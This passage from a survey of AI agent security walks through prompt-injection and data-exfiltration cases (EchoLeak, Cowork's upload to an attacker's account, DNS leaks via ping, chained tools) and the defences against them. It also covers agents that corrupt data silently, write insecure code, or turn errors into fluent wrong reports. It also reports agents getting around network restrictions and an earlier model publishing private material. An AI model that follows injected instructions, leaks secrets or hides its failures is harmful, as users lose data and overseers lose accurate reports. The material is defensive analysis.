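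The Trajectory Labs result is strong evidence of resistance to the kinds of attack it included, but it covered only 72 scenarios. Even with no failures, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be breakable within ten attempts, at the 95% confidence level. Rehberger's attack, published the same month that auto mode became the default, was of a different kind. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a package's documentation lists a normal-looking setup step that fetches a second, malicious package.

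*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the opposite position, that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Rules enforced outside the model should then hold no matter what the model requests. The researchers, several of whom worked on attacks against image-recognition models, point out that attackers repeatedly defeated model-based defences in that field and have done so again with language models. They conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past such defences. They still value robust models because more robust models reduce the burden on the other defences.

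It is unclear how much models would have to improve to refute this conjecture. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) discussed results in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts and 63.0% of the time within 100 attempts. He concluded that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will succeed. The figures for Opus 4.7, 0.1% and 5 to 6%, are far lower, though they may come from a different test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that attackers have kept succeeding without a substantial increase in effort. That seems out of date for the best current models, because it is a real improvement in security if an attack takes hundreds of attempts instead of ten.

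Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter objected that the paper Schneier linked to is about jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules, and does not prove that injection is unavoidable. The commenter also suggested that a future architecture might not mix trusted and untrusted text in one stream. Both objections are fair, but current agents do mix the two kinds of text. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

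The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Anthropic writes that protection at the model will never be 100% effective and "can't stand alone", and Microsoft advises users of OpenClaw to assume that the agent will eventually process malicious input. The remaining dispute is over how much access an agent should have when its model is the main defence. An attack success rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for an agent that can only edit a copy of a public repository, but it is hard to accept for one that has credentials for a production database and constantly reads comments from strangers, because a single successful attack could do more damage than all the good the agent has done.

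If the model is treated as untrusted, somebody has to write the rules enforced outside it, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that these rules must change with each task. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent gets a vague request such as "fix this bug" and discovers while working that it needs to install a package or follow the README's build steps. Rules that are too tight prevent the fix, but rules loose enough to allow any fix also allow much of what an attacker would want. Deriving rules from a user's request and verifying that they match what the user meant is still an open research problem.

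## How data leaks out through an agent

Data can leak through an agent only if the agent can read it and there is a route to someone who is not entitled to it. Security engineers call this exfiltration. An agent has many possible routes, including some that developers don't think of as ways to send data.

### Routes out

A web request sends data as well as fetching it, because the server receives the full address of the requested page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these addresses. If an agent follows instructions on a hostile page and requests an address containing an API key, whoever runs the server can read the key in the log.

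In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had an agent summarise web pages that contained an instruction to send an API key to an attacker's server. At least one request reached the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), compared with none of 120 runs on harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary showed no sign of the leak.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the model was small, its instructions were minimal, and the key was already in its context. The 88% is therefore weak evidence about the best current models. The 95% is more likely to apply to them too, because a request made by a tool does not appear in the answer unless the model mentions it.

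The application that displays the agent's answer can leak data by making a web request. If the answer contains an image, the application may fetch it from whatever address the model wrote, so the agent doesn't need a network tool. The SpAIware attack on ChatGPT used an invisible image in this way, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Chat apps such as Telegram and Slack also fetch previews of links. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that fetching a preview makes the same kind of request as clicking the link, so data can leave as soon as the agent replies.

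Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse an image leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. The attacker only had to send an email that Copilot would retrieve when the user later asked it a question. Four controls failed:

- The classifier for injected instructions passed the email because it read like an ordinary business request.
- The filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
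- The application loaded the image without asking the user.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. This service passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The security company Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

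Looking up a server's name can leak data even if no connection follows. A computer first asks the domain name system (DNS) for the server's numerical address, and the query eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. If the name contains a secret, the owner receives it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code leaked keys from a .env file in this way. Claude Code asked for approval before running many network commands, but not before running ping, which tests whether another machine responds. Ping looks up whatever name it is given, so it can leak data even though sending data is not its purpose.

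Agents also publish text as part of their work, such as the public commit and pull request in the bug-fixing job. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in GitHub's official MCP server that let an agent read an attacker's public issue, read the user's private repositories and open a pull request revealing what it found. Every step used GitHub, so limiting the agent to GitHub's domain would not have prevented the leak.

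An agent can also leak data by giving outsiders access to its machine. The coding agent Devin had a tool that made a port on its machine public so that people could test a web application. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that a hostile web page got Devin to expose its entire file system this way. Devin only had to send out a short web address, and the attacker could then download the files.

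### Disclosure to the wrong people

Any of these routes can also leak data by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an earlier version of the model prepared code-related material for an employee and posted it as a public GitHub gist, a page for sharing code snippets, although the employee had not wanted it to be public. As with the email to the wrong Mike, the agent completed the task but misjudged who should see the result.

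It is therefore useful to check who will be able to see the effects of a write action before an agent takes it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a ChatGPT security setting, advises administrators not to enable write actions in connected apps, even trusted ones, unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. The same check helps with accidental leaks, because a tool call that posts a comment to a company's private issue tracker may look almost identical to one that posts to a public project, where anyone can read it.

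Access to what an agent has written can also change later. If a company makes a private repository public, its old commits usually become public too, including any keys that an agent committed when only colleagues could read them.

### The three conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

1. The agent has access to private data.
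2. It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control.
3. It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Willison advises users to avoid this combination entirely. Vendors usually fix such a flaw by blocking the route by which data leaves their own product, but they can't protect someone who combines tools from different sources, such as one that reads private documents and another that posts to the web.

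Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Because the third property includes changing state, the rule also covers harms other than leaks, such as when an injected instruction makes an agent delete records.

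Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The table adds the equivalent choices for the bug-fixing agent.

| Property removed | Email-Bot | Bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs [A] | Reads email only from trusted senders | Reads only text by project members |
| Sensitive systems or private data [B] | Works in a test environment with no real data | Has no real keys and no login to the repository |
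| Changing state or communicating [C] | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Publishes nothing until a person has read it, and has no other network access |

Removing the first property from the bug-fixing agent would defeat its purpose, since the bug report comes from a stranger. Removing the keys does little harm if the tests can run without them, but the login for pushing code also gives access to a sensitive system. The third option is probably the most practical, because somebody should review the repair before publication anyway. The reviewer has to check for leaked data as well as bad code.

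An agent can also change configuration during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. Any hostile text from the web would still be in its context, so the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those systems.

Both frameworks address attacks, and neither covers every leak. Suppose the developer asks the agent to attach the full test log to the public bug report, forgetting that one failing test prints the application's keys. The agent could leak the keys without anyone trying to mislead it and without reading any text from outsiders. It would still satisfy the Rule of Two, since it has only private data and a way to communicate. Meta states that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

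*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more general set of conditions. It concerns models with a hidden malicious policy, and describes a successful leak as requiring

*S* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *E* ∧ *R*

where *S* is access to a secret, *T* is the activation of a trigger, *A* is the authority to propose or carry out an action, *E* is a permitted route out, and *R* is an adversary who can receive or decode the result. The symbol ∧ means "and", so removing any one condition prevents the leak. For an accident, *T* could be the developer's careless request and *R* anyone who opens the bug report. Screening untrusted content removes only one kind of trigger, while restricting the secret or the route out works against accidents and attacks alike.

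### When the user supplies the instruction

The three conditions are harder to apply to Anthropic's phishing exercise. Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had received the prompt in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a collaborator to run something.

The text counts as untrusted content under Willison's definition because an attacker wrote it. But it arrived as the user's own message, so a developer who had kept web pages and strangers' comments out of the agent's context would still have been exposed.

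The employee's judgement failed first, and the model's defences then had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped the leak, either a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or an egress control that blocked the outgoing request whatever its purpose.

These controls need careful configuration. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, so a user may have to exclude the credentials folder explicitly. Its network control prompts the user to confirm new domains, and an employee who already believes the email might confirm this one too. NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of blocked destinations that individual users cannot override.

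The 24 successes all came from one prompt, so they measure how reliably Claude followed that prompt, not how often phishing works. Staff later shared the prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread to detect if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files sent to an approved address

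Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use it to steal a user's documents. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and a document from the internet that was supposed to help analyse them. The document contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded a loan document to that account without asking the user for approval.

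The virtual machine confined Cowork to the folder the user had chosen, but the confidential files were in that folder because the user wanted Cowork to read them. The egress proxy, a program that handles all outgoing traffic, allowed the file upload because its list of approved domains had to include Anthropic's own. Anthropic's server received a valid key and stored the file in the key's account. No component checked whether that account was connected to the user.

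Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but that did not stop the attack either, because the attacker supplied a different key. In another test, PromptArmor got a stronger model, Opus 4.5, to leak customer records through the same weakness, though a stronger model might have resisted the hidden text in this attack. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Willison (2026) described the attack as a creative workaround for the domain list.

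Anthropic now considers each entry on its list of approved domains a "capability grant", where it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, because approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. Approving Anthropic's address so that Cowork could query the model also allowed Cowork to upload files to any Anthropic account. In EchoLeak, approving the Teams service for images also approved its ability to fetch other addresses. In another incident, agents under test got around network restrictions through a package service that could make outside requests for them.

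Before approving a domain, an administrator needs to know whether it accepts uploads, whose accounts can receive them, and whether it can forward requests elsewhere. A documentation site that only serves fixed pages gives an agent very little ability to send data out. A code-hosting site lets people read source code, but it may also let them post comments, create public pages and push to other repositories.

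### Two harmless tools

Approving tools one at a time has a similar weakness. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of a configuration auditor and a notifier. The auditor checks the .env file for errors and writes a report to a temporary file, but has no network access. The notifier reads a summary file and sends it to a team's web address, but has no permission to read files containing credentials. If an agent runs the auditor and then gives its report to the notifier, the credentials leave the machine even though both tools stayed within their permissions.

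Because the agent connects the tools, a work ticket that asks it to audit the configuration and post a summary can trigger a credential leak. In tests of this kind of attack, an unprotected agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 33 of 35 leaks (94.3%). Five scanners that inspect tools individually flagged none of the study's 32 tools. This was almost inevitable because the tools contained no malicious code, and flagging them would arguably have been a mistake.

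Banning the tools would also block useful work. In the study's harmless tasks, for example, agents used one of them to post test results to Slack. A company could instead let the notifier read only a folder that the auditor cannot write to, but sending genuine audit reports would then take extra work. Shah and Kathrotia built a defence that tracks secrets from file to file and gives each tool its own temporary permissions. It stopped all 35 leaks, although in one case 18 bytes of a test secret reached a listener on the same machine first.

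The Rule of Two also has to be applied to everything the agent can do in a session, because each tool would pass on its own. The auditor has private data but cannot communicate, and the notifier can communicate but should have no private data.

### Egress proxies

An egress proxy restricts where data can go. In Claude Code's sandbox, processes can reach the network only through a proxy running outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested domain and prompts the user about new ones. Anthropic considers both file and network isolation necessary. Without network isolation, an agent could send out any key it can read, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

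A proxy that allows connections only to approved domains works well against an unknown server. Lan and colleagues tested each defence 30 times against their most reliable attack. A warning in the system prompt not to follow instructions from web pages reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%, and marking the page as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved domains reduced the success rate to zero, but this was the easiest case for the list because the researchers chose a domain that was clearly not on it. They acknowledge that attackers could go through a legitimate site instead.

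DNS lookups need a separate rule, since they can carry data out before the proxy receives a request. NVIDIA recommends allowing only designated trusted DNS servers. It also advises against saving approvals, because an attacker could later exploit an exception the user made for a legitimate purpose. Without saved approvals, users face more interruptions and approval fatigue.

Many proxies can read only the name of the destination because the rest of the traffic is encrypted. Shah and Kathrotia's proxy works this way, and they warn that a large hosting network shared by many sites could hide the real destination. Such a proxy also could not have checked which account Cowork was uploading to. Decrypting the traffic allows more specific rules, but it also lets the proxy read everything the agent sends. The company then has to maintain more of its own security code, which is the part that failed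 most often in Anthropic's products.

Checking outgoing requests for sensitive data is another option, but splitting a secret across several requests can defeat it. When Lan and colleagues had the agent split the key into four pieces, a check of the first request would have found sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7%. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, with anything reaching the attacker in only 77% of runs, down from about 99%. The study's figures for checking the first three requests are lower than those for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition, so only the single-request figures are usable.

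ChatGPT automatically fetches a web address only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secret. For any other address, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the system can show the user what information it would send. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to ignore them.

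This rule still leaves a small leak, because the agent's choice of page can convey information. If an attacker has *n* public pages, one request can reveal up to log₂ *n* bits. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger calls the rule a significant improvement but suggests also preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session. He also warns that developers have to apply the rule in every product. OpenAI's earlier protection was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

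Stricter limits can make an agent much less useful. As of December 2026, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts browsing to saved copies of pages and disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads for analysis. OpenAI recommends it only for people who handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. The mode does not guarantee that no data will leak, and it does not affect network access in Codex.

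### Credentials outside the sandbox

An egress proxy limits where a stolen key can be sent, but it is safer never to give the agent the key. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) identifies the underlying problem as an agent that can both use a credential and reveal it. A credential broker lets the agent use the key without holding it. The broker keeps the key outside the sandbox, adds it to the agent's requests and forwards them to the service.

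*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker of this type for AI agents in healthcare. The agent sends its requests to a companion container that holds all the credentials. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker but cannot copy the credentials and use them elsewhere. The broker also limits the rate, destination and size of requests, so an attacker would have trouble sending out a large database quickly. The git proxy for Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud uses the same principle. The sandbox contains a credential that works only with this proxy, which checks the request and then replaces the credential with the real GitHub token.

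In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested such a broker made by their own company, Corvic. Code in the sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers found no credential in its environment variables or the usual files. The broker also did not send the credential to other sites. All 16 checks passed, but the test was small and did not cover redirects. This gap could be important because a redirect can send a request to a different site after the broker has approved it.

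A second connector, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. No data leaked, but the agent could not do its job. Every service has its own way of accepting credentials, so somebody has to configure and test each connection. In the bug-fixing job, the application may also need to load its keys from the .env file at startup. The developer would then have to change the application or supply keys that work only with a test service.

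The larger limitation is that an agent can still misuse a key it cannot see. Kenney and colleagues gave an over-privileged connector a risk score of 20 out of 25 without the broker and 15 with it. The scores are only their judgement, but the small reduction makes sense because if the key allows access to every customer record, an agent can request all the records through the broker and then leak them.

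### Short-lived tokens and session-bound requests

If an agent must hold a credential, a token that expires soon and covers only the current task does less damage if it leaks. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and having a broker issue short-lived tokens when needed. Cowork's virtual machine receives a single-session token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

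A short lifetime gives an attacker less time to use a stolen token, but an automated attack may need only seconds. A token that expires during a long job can also interrupt the agent's work if nothing renews it. Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do with the token for as long as it works, but someone has to decide in advance what the task requires. If they forget, for example, that the task's tests need to download a private package, the agent will get stuck.

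Permissions are also often too coarse to prevent a leak. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits sending email but does not specify the recipient, the content or the task, so an agent could use it to email the wrong person. A separate rule has to check the recipient, but a strict rule would stop the agent from writing to a new customer without approval.

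Binding a token to one agent or session prevents someone who steals it from using it elsewhere. Unlike an ordinary API key, a bound token requires proof that the request comes from the right agent, for example through a second key that never leaves the agent's machine. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a small broker that issues short-lived tokens bound to a particular agent. When one agent delegates work to another, the broker issues a new token with the same permissions or fewer. The broker blocked token theft and reuse, along with three other attacks that succeeded in the default setup. The researchers built the broker and the test scenarios themselves, so the result shows that the design works as intended but not how well it would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

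Anthropic's fix for Cowork prevents the agent from using someone else's credential. A proxy inside the virtual machine decrypts traffic to Anthropic's address and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks instructions that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy has to run in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. The token check presumably also prevents users from using a legitimate second Anthropic account from code running in Cowork.

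This check works because a Cowork session should normally send files to only one Anthropic account. It would be much less useful for GitHub, where the bug-fixing agent can use its own token to post to a public page. If the agent puts the API keys in the pull request, the token and repository are both correct, so only a check of the text would catch the leak.

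## How an agent damages the data it transforms

An agent can damage a file even when it has permission to write to it, leaks no data and is not under attack. Suppose the developer in the bug-fixing job also asks the agent to reformat a settings file, and the agent changes a time limit from 300 seconds to 30. This is silent corruption, an unrequested change or loss in data that produces no error message.

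A wrong value rarely stops a program, so it usually produces no error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples of database queries that run cleanly but group records by the wrong key, and of explanations that describe a query as leaving out trial accounts when it counted them.

*Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent for data analysis, scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. In one such error, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it combined them without specifying which rows belonged together and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. The 69.8% is a share of failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often the agent fails.

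### Edits and their inverses

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage builds up over a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including Python code, accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each of its 310 work environments has a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and 5 to 10 editing tasks.

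To grade an edit, researchers normally need a correct version to compare it with, and writing one for every task in 52 fields would take a great deal of expert time. Laban and colleagues instead chose edits that a model can reverse, so that the original document serves as the answer key:

1. The model receives a document and an instruction. One task is to split a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense.
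2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and the opposite instruction, to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger. A perfect model would have restored it exactly.
4. The next pair of instructions starts from the result, including any errors. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

If *s* is the original document and *ŝ* is the version after *k* interactions, the score is

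RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

where sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, written below as a percentage. Each domain has its own program for calculating it. For recipes, the ingredients make up 40% of the score, the steps 40% and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. A 25% loss is therefore a drop of 25 points in a weighted score, and does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

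Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the three best, along with the older GPT-4o.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models of April 2026 lost 25 points on average, and all 19 together lost an average of 50. Python was the main exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this threshold in 11 of the 52 domains. A coding agent may therefore be much more reliable with a project's Python files than with the documentation and data in the same project.

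The method cannot show which half of a round trip caused an error. It could also give too high a score to a model that does very little, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps and found that models at least partly attempted the task in 93.8% of them. But 16.7% of those attempts were only partial, so the scores may be slightly too high.

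### Size, distractors and tools

Several conditions affected how much GPT-5.4 lost over 20 interactions:

- With documents of 1,000 tokens it finished at 91.4%, and with documents of 10,000 tokens at 59.9%. Each additional 1,000 tokens cost about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20.
- Each environment normally included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which were on the same topic but irrelevant to the edits. Removing them raised the final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, although it made almost no difference after the first round trip.
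- Giving the model tools to read files, write files and run code lowered the final score from 71.5% to 68.3%. Across four GPT models, tools cost an average of 6 points.
- In a smaller comparison, repeating the same edit and its inverse left the score at 87.1%, against 66.9% when the tasks varied.

The loss also continued beyond 20 interactions, although it slowed down. After 100 interactions GPT-5.4 was at 58.7%.

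The result for tools is surprising because a model can use code to change one line of a file and leave the rest alone, but the models often didn't do this. GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and wrote out the files itself for 49%, while GPT-4.1 used code alone for only 10%. Laban and colleagues built a basic harness for this experiment, so their result does not show that a product such as Codex or Claude Code would do worse than a model without tools.

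Some evidence suggests that editing only the relevant parts of a document helps. *LEDGER* (2026) tested a system that uses a map of the dependencies within a document to find the passages an edit affects. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system achieved 80% consistency, compared with 53% when the model worked on the full document.

### Why 1.4% per interaction is misleading

If every interaction lost the same fraction *r* of the score, a total loss of 25% over 20 interactions would mean

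(1 − *r*)^20 = 0.75, so *r* = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

Losses averaged about 1.4% per interaction but were far from even. Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues defined as drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip, accounted for 81% to 86% of the three best models' losses.

With Claude Opus 4.6, about half of the runs (49.7%) had a critical failure. These failures lowered the score by an average of about 54 points in the runs that had one, or 26.6 points across all runs. Smaller drops added up to only about 4 points per run. The average therefore combines documents that stayed almost intact with others that lost around half their score.

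This makes it hard to judge a model by trying it out. GPT-5.4 completed the first round trip without a critical failure in 86% of runs, so a user who carefully checked two edits would usually have found nothing seriously wrong. Early scores also did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

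Stronger models also left damage that is harder to notice. Laban and colleagues counted the elements of each document, such as ledger entries or ingredients, before and after editing. Missing elements accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest came from elements that were present but wrong, which are harder to spot because they look like correct ones and don't make the document shorter.

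### Limits of the study and newer systems

The researchers later clarified their claims in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long series of edits with little human checking. The test does not measure overall capability, task completion or user satisfaction, and the researchers do not regard it as an argument against using AI at work. The note puts the loss at 19% to 34% for strong models and below 1% for Python. It says production systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialised tools, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements of how much these help.

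Today's models would probably score higher, since GPT-5.4 scored 57 points above GPT-4o after only 16 months of development. Newer systems still make unrequested changes in other tests, but those tests used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three products on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. On 50 simple tasks, Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made every requested change correctly, but a hidden sheet became visible in eight workbooks. The 50 hardest tasks each required the agent to update a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document, and none of the three products met all the requirements of any task. A program judged the files by strict comparison, so it may have rejected some that a person would accept.

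Some of the errors would matter to any user. In one output from another product, WorkBuddy, the average in a spreadsheet was correct, but the agent had reportedly replaced the formula with a fixed number, so the average would be wrong once someone changed the data. In another output, the agent correctly changed a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice must be compliant.

Agents make unrequested changes to Word documents as well as spreadsheets. In *WordInferBench* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left everything outside the requested edit intact in 89.6% of tasks where it had to infer the edit's details from the document.

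### Working code with a security flaw

When an agent turns a description into code, the code may do everything the user asked and still contain a flaw an attacker can exploit. The flaw does no harm until someone deploys the code, perhaps months later and on another machine.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They removed the code affected by 150 real vulnerabilities and asked agents to rewrite it from a description of what it did. For each vulnerability, one task covered a single function, another a whole file and a third a larger part of the project. The descriptions never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

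The six models wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and resisted the attack, at 25.1% of tasks. Its code worked in about 90% of tasks, so roughly 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) similarly found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of working code written by agents.

One task was to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded files. Kimi K3 wrote the code, compiled the project and ran 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it read the files with a default loader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects in the program. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

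These rates do not apply to ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues built every task around a real vulnerability and favoured difficult ones, while much ordinary code offers little opportunity for a serious flaw. But code that passed the tests may still contain flaws they did not cover. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* cites an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI, over 90% of which had at least one vulnerability.

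Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 24.7% to 46.2% and hardly affected whether the code worked, but most solutions still failed. The reminder helped least where security depends on a policy that the description leaves out, such as which data to withhold from a user. An agent can add a missing bounds check without any information about the business, but it can't enforce a rule about who may see salaries unless someone supplies that rule.

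### Checks on the finished file

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a sheet of three expenses without changing any amounts. The table shows the correct sheet, four possible errors and the checks that would catch them. The schema test requires only a name and a number in each row.

| | Correct | Figure altered | Figures swapped | Row lost | Formula replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 340 | 430 | 85 | 340 | 340 |
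| Meals | 85 | 85 | 340 | 85 | 85 |
| Taxi | 45 | 45 | 45 | missing | 45 |
| Total | 470 (formula) | 560 | 470 | 425 | 470 (typed in) |
| *Schema test* | | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| *Row count* | | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| *Comparison of totals* | | Catches | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| *Checksum of the three amounts* | | Catches | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| *Full diff, including formulas* | | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches |

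A diff lists every difference between two versions of a file. It shows all four errors here, but somebody has to read it. Version history lets the user restore the old file. Diffs work best when the task should change very little. If the agent reformats a whole settings file, the diff may mark every line, and the reader has to find the wrong time limit among hundreds of harmless changes. Office files need special comparison software because they are compressed packages that an ordinary text diff cannot usefully display.

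A schema test checks that data has the right form, such as a number in the amount column. It can catch a broken file, but not a wrong value that has the right form. *PatchWrite* (2026) tested a similar gate that accepts an edit to a scientific manuscript only if the document still compiles and its citations and numbers match the evidence. For one type of fault, the gate accepted all 24 of a model's repairs, but only 16 fixed the problem.

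A checksum is a short value calculated from data, and practically any change to the data changes it. This makes it suitable for checking parts of a file that must stay identical. If the user had asked the agent to convert the expenses to euros, the checksum would have changed even if every conversion was right.

Row counts and totals are often invariants, properties that should stay the same after an edit. Checking them takes very little work and can catch very large errors. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent's code read the first row of some scientific data as column names. When the code then joined the files, it produced a table 260 times the correct size and raised no error. A simple rule that flagged growth above fivefold caught the problem on a sample of 100 rows.

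An automatic check can only test an invariant that somebody thought of beforehand. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that had 22 documented incidents of silent failure in eight weeks, despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. In the type that Wu considers most dangerous, the model turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user.

### Scripts in place of rewriting

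An agent can write a script to edit the file instead of having the model reproduce all the content. The script applies the same rule to every row and leaves everything else untouched, which largely removes the risk of a random slip in one row. A developer can also read the script, which is much easier than comparing ten thousand converted amounts. However, a mistake in the rule will affect every row it applies to.

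A script may also work on the test data and fail later. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) had 11 models write data pipelines, programs that keep a table up to date as new records arrive. Between 86% and 100% of each model's pipelines gave the right answer when run once on a fixed set of data. Kothari then delivered the same records late, twice, out of order or after a crash, and compared the final table with one calculated from the complete set. Among the pipelines that had passed the single run, the share that now produced a wrong table without reporting an error ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.2% for Codestral, with Opus 5 at 16.7%.

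Warning one model about these conditions reduced its rate of silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised its rate of pipeline crashes from 9.0% to 37.0%. The user is still better off, because a crash is visible immediately, while a wrong revenue figure may go into a report. Running a pipeline twice on the same data would catch some of these faults, but Kothari points out that the existing benchmarks he examined do not do this.

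### Independent review

A reviewer can catch errors that no fixed rule anticipates, such as the missing condition in the payment terms. The reviewer needs the original file and the request as well as the result, since the altered sheet in the table looks reasonable on its own.

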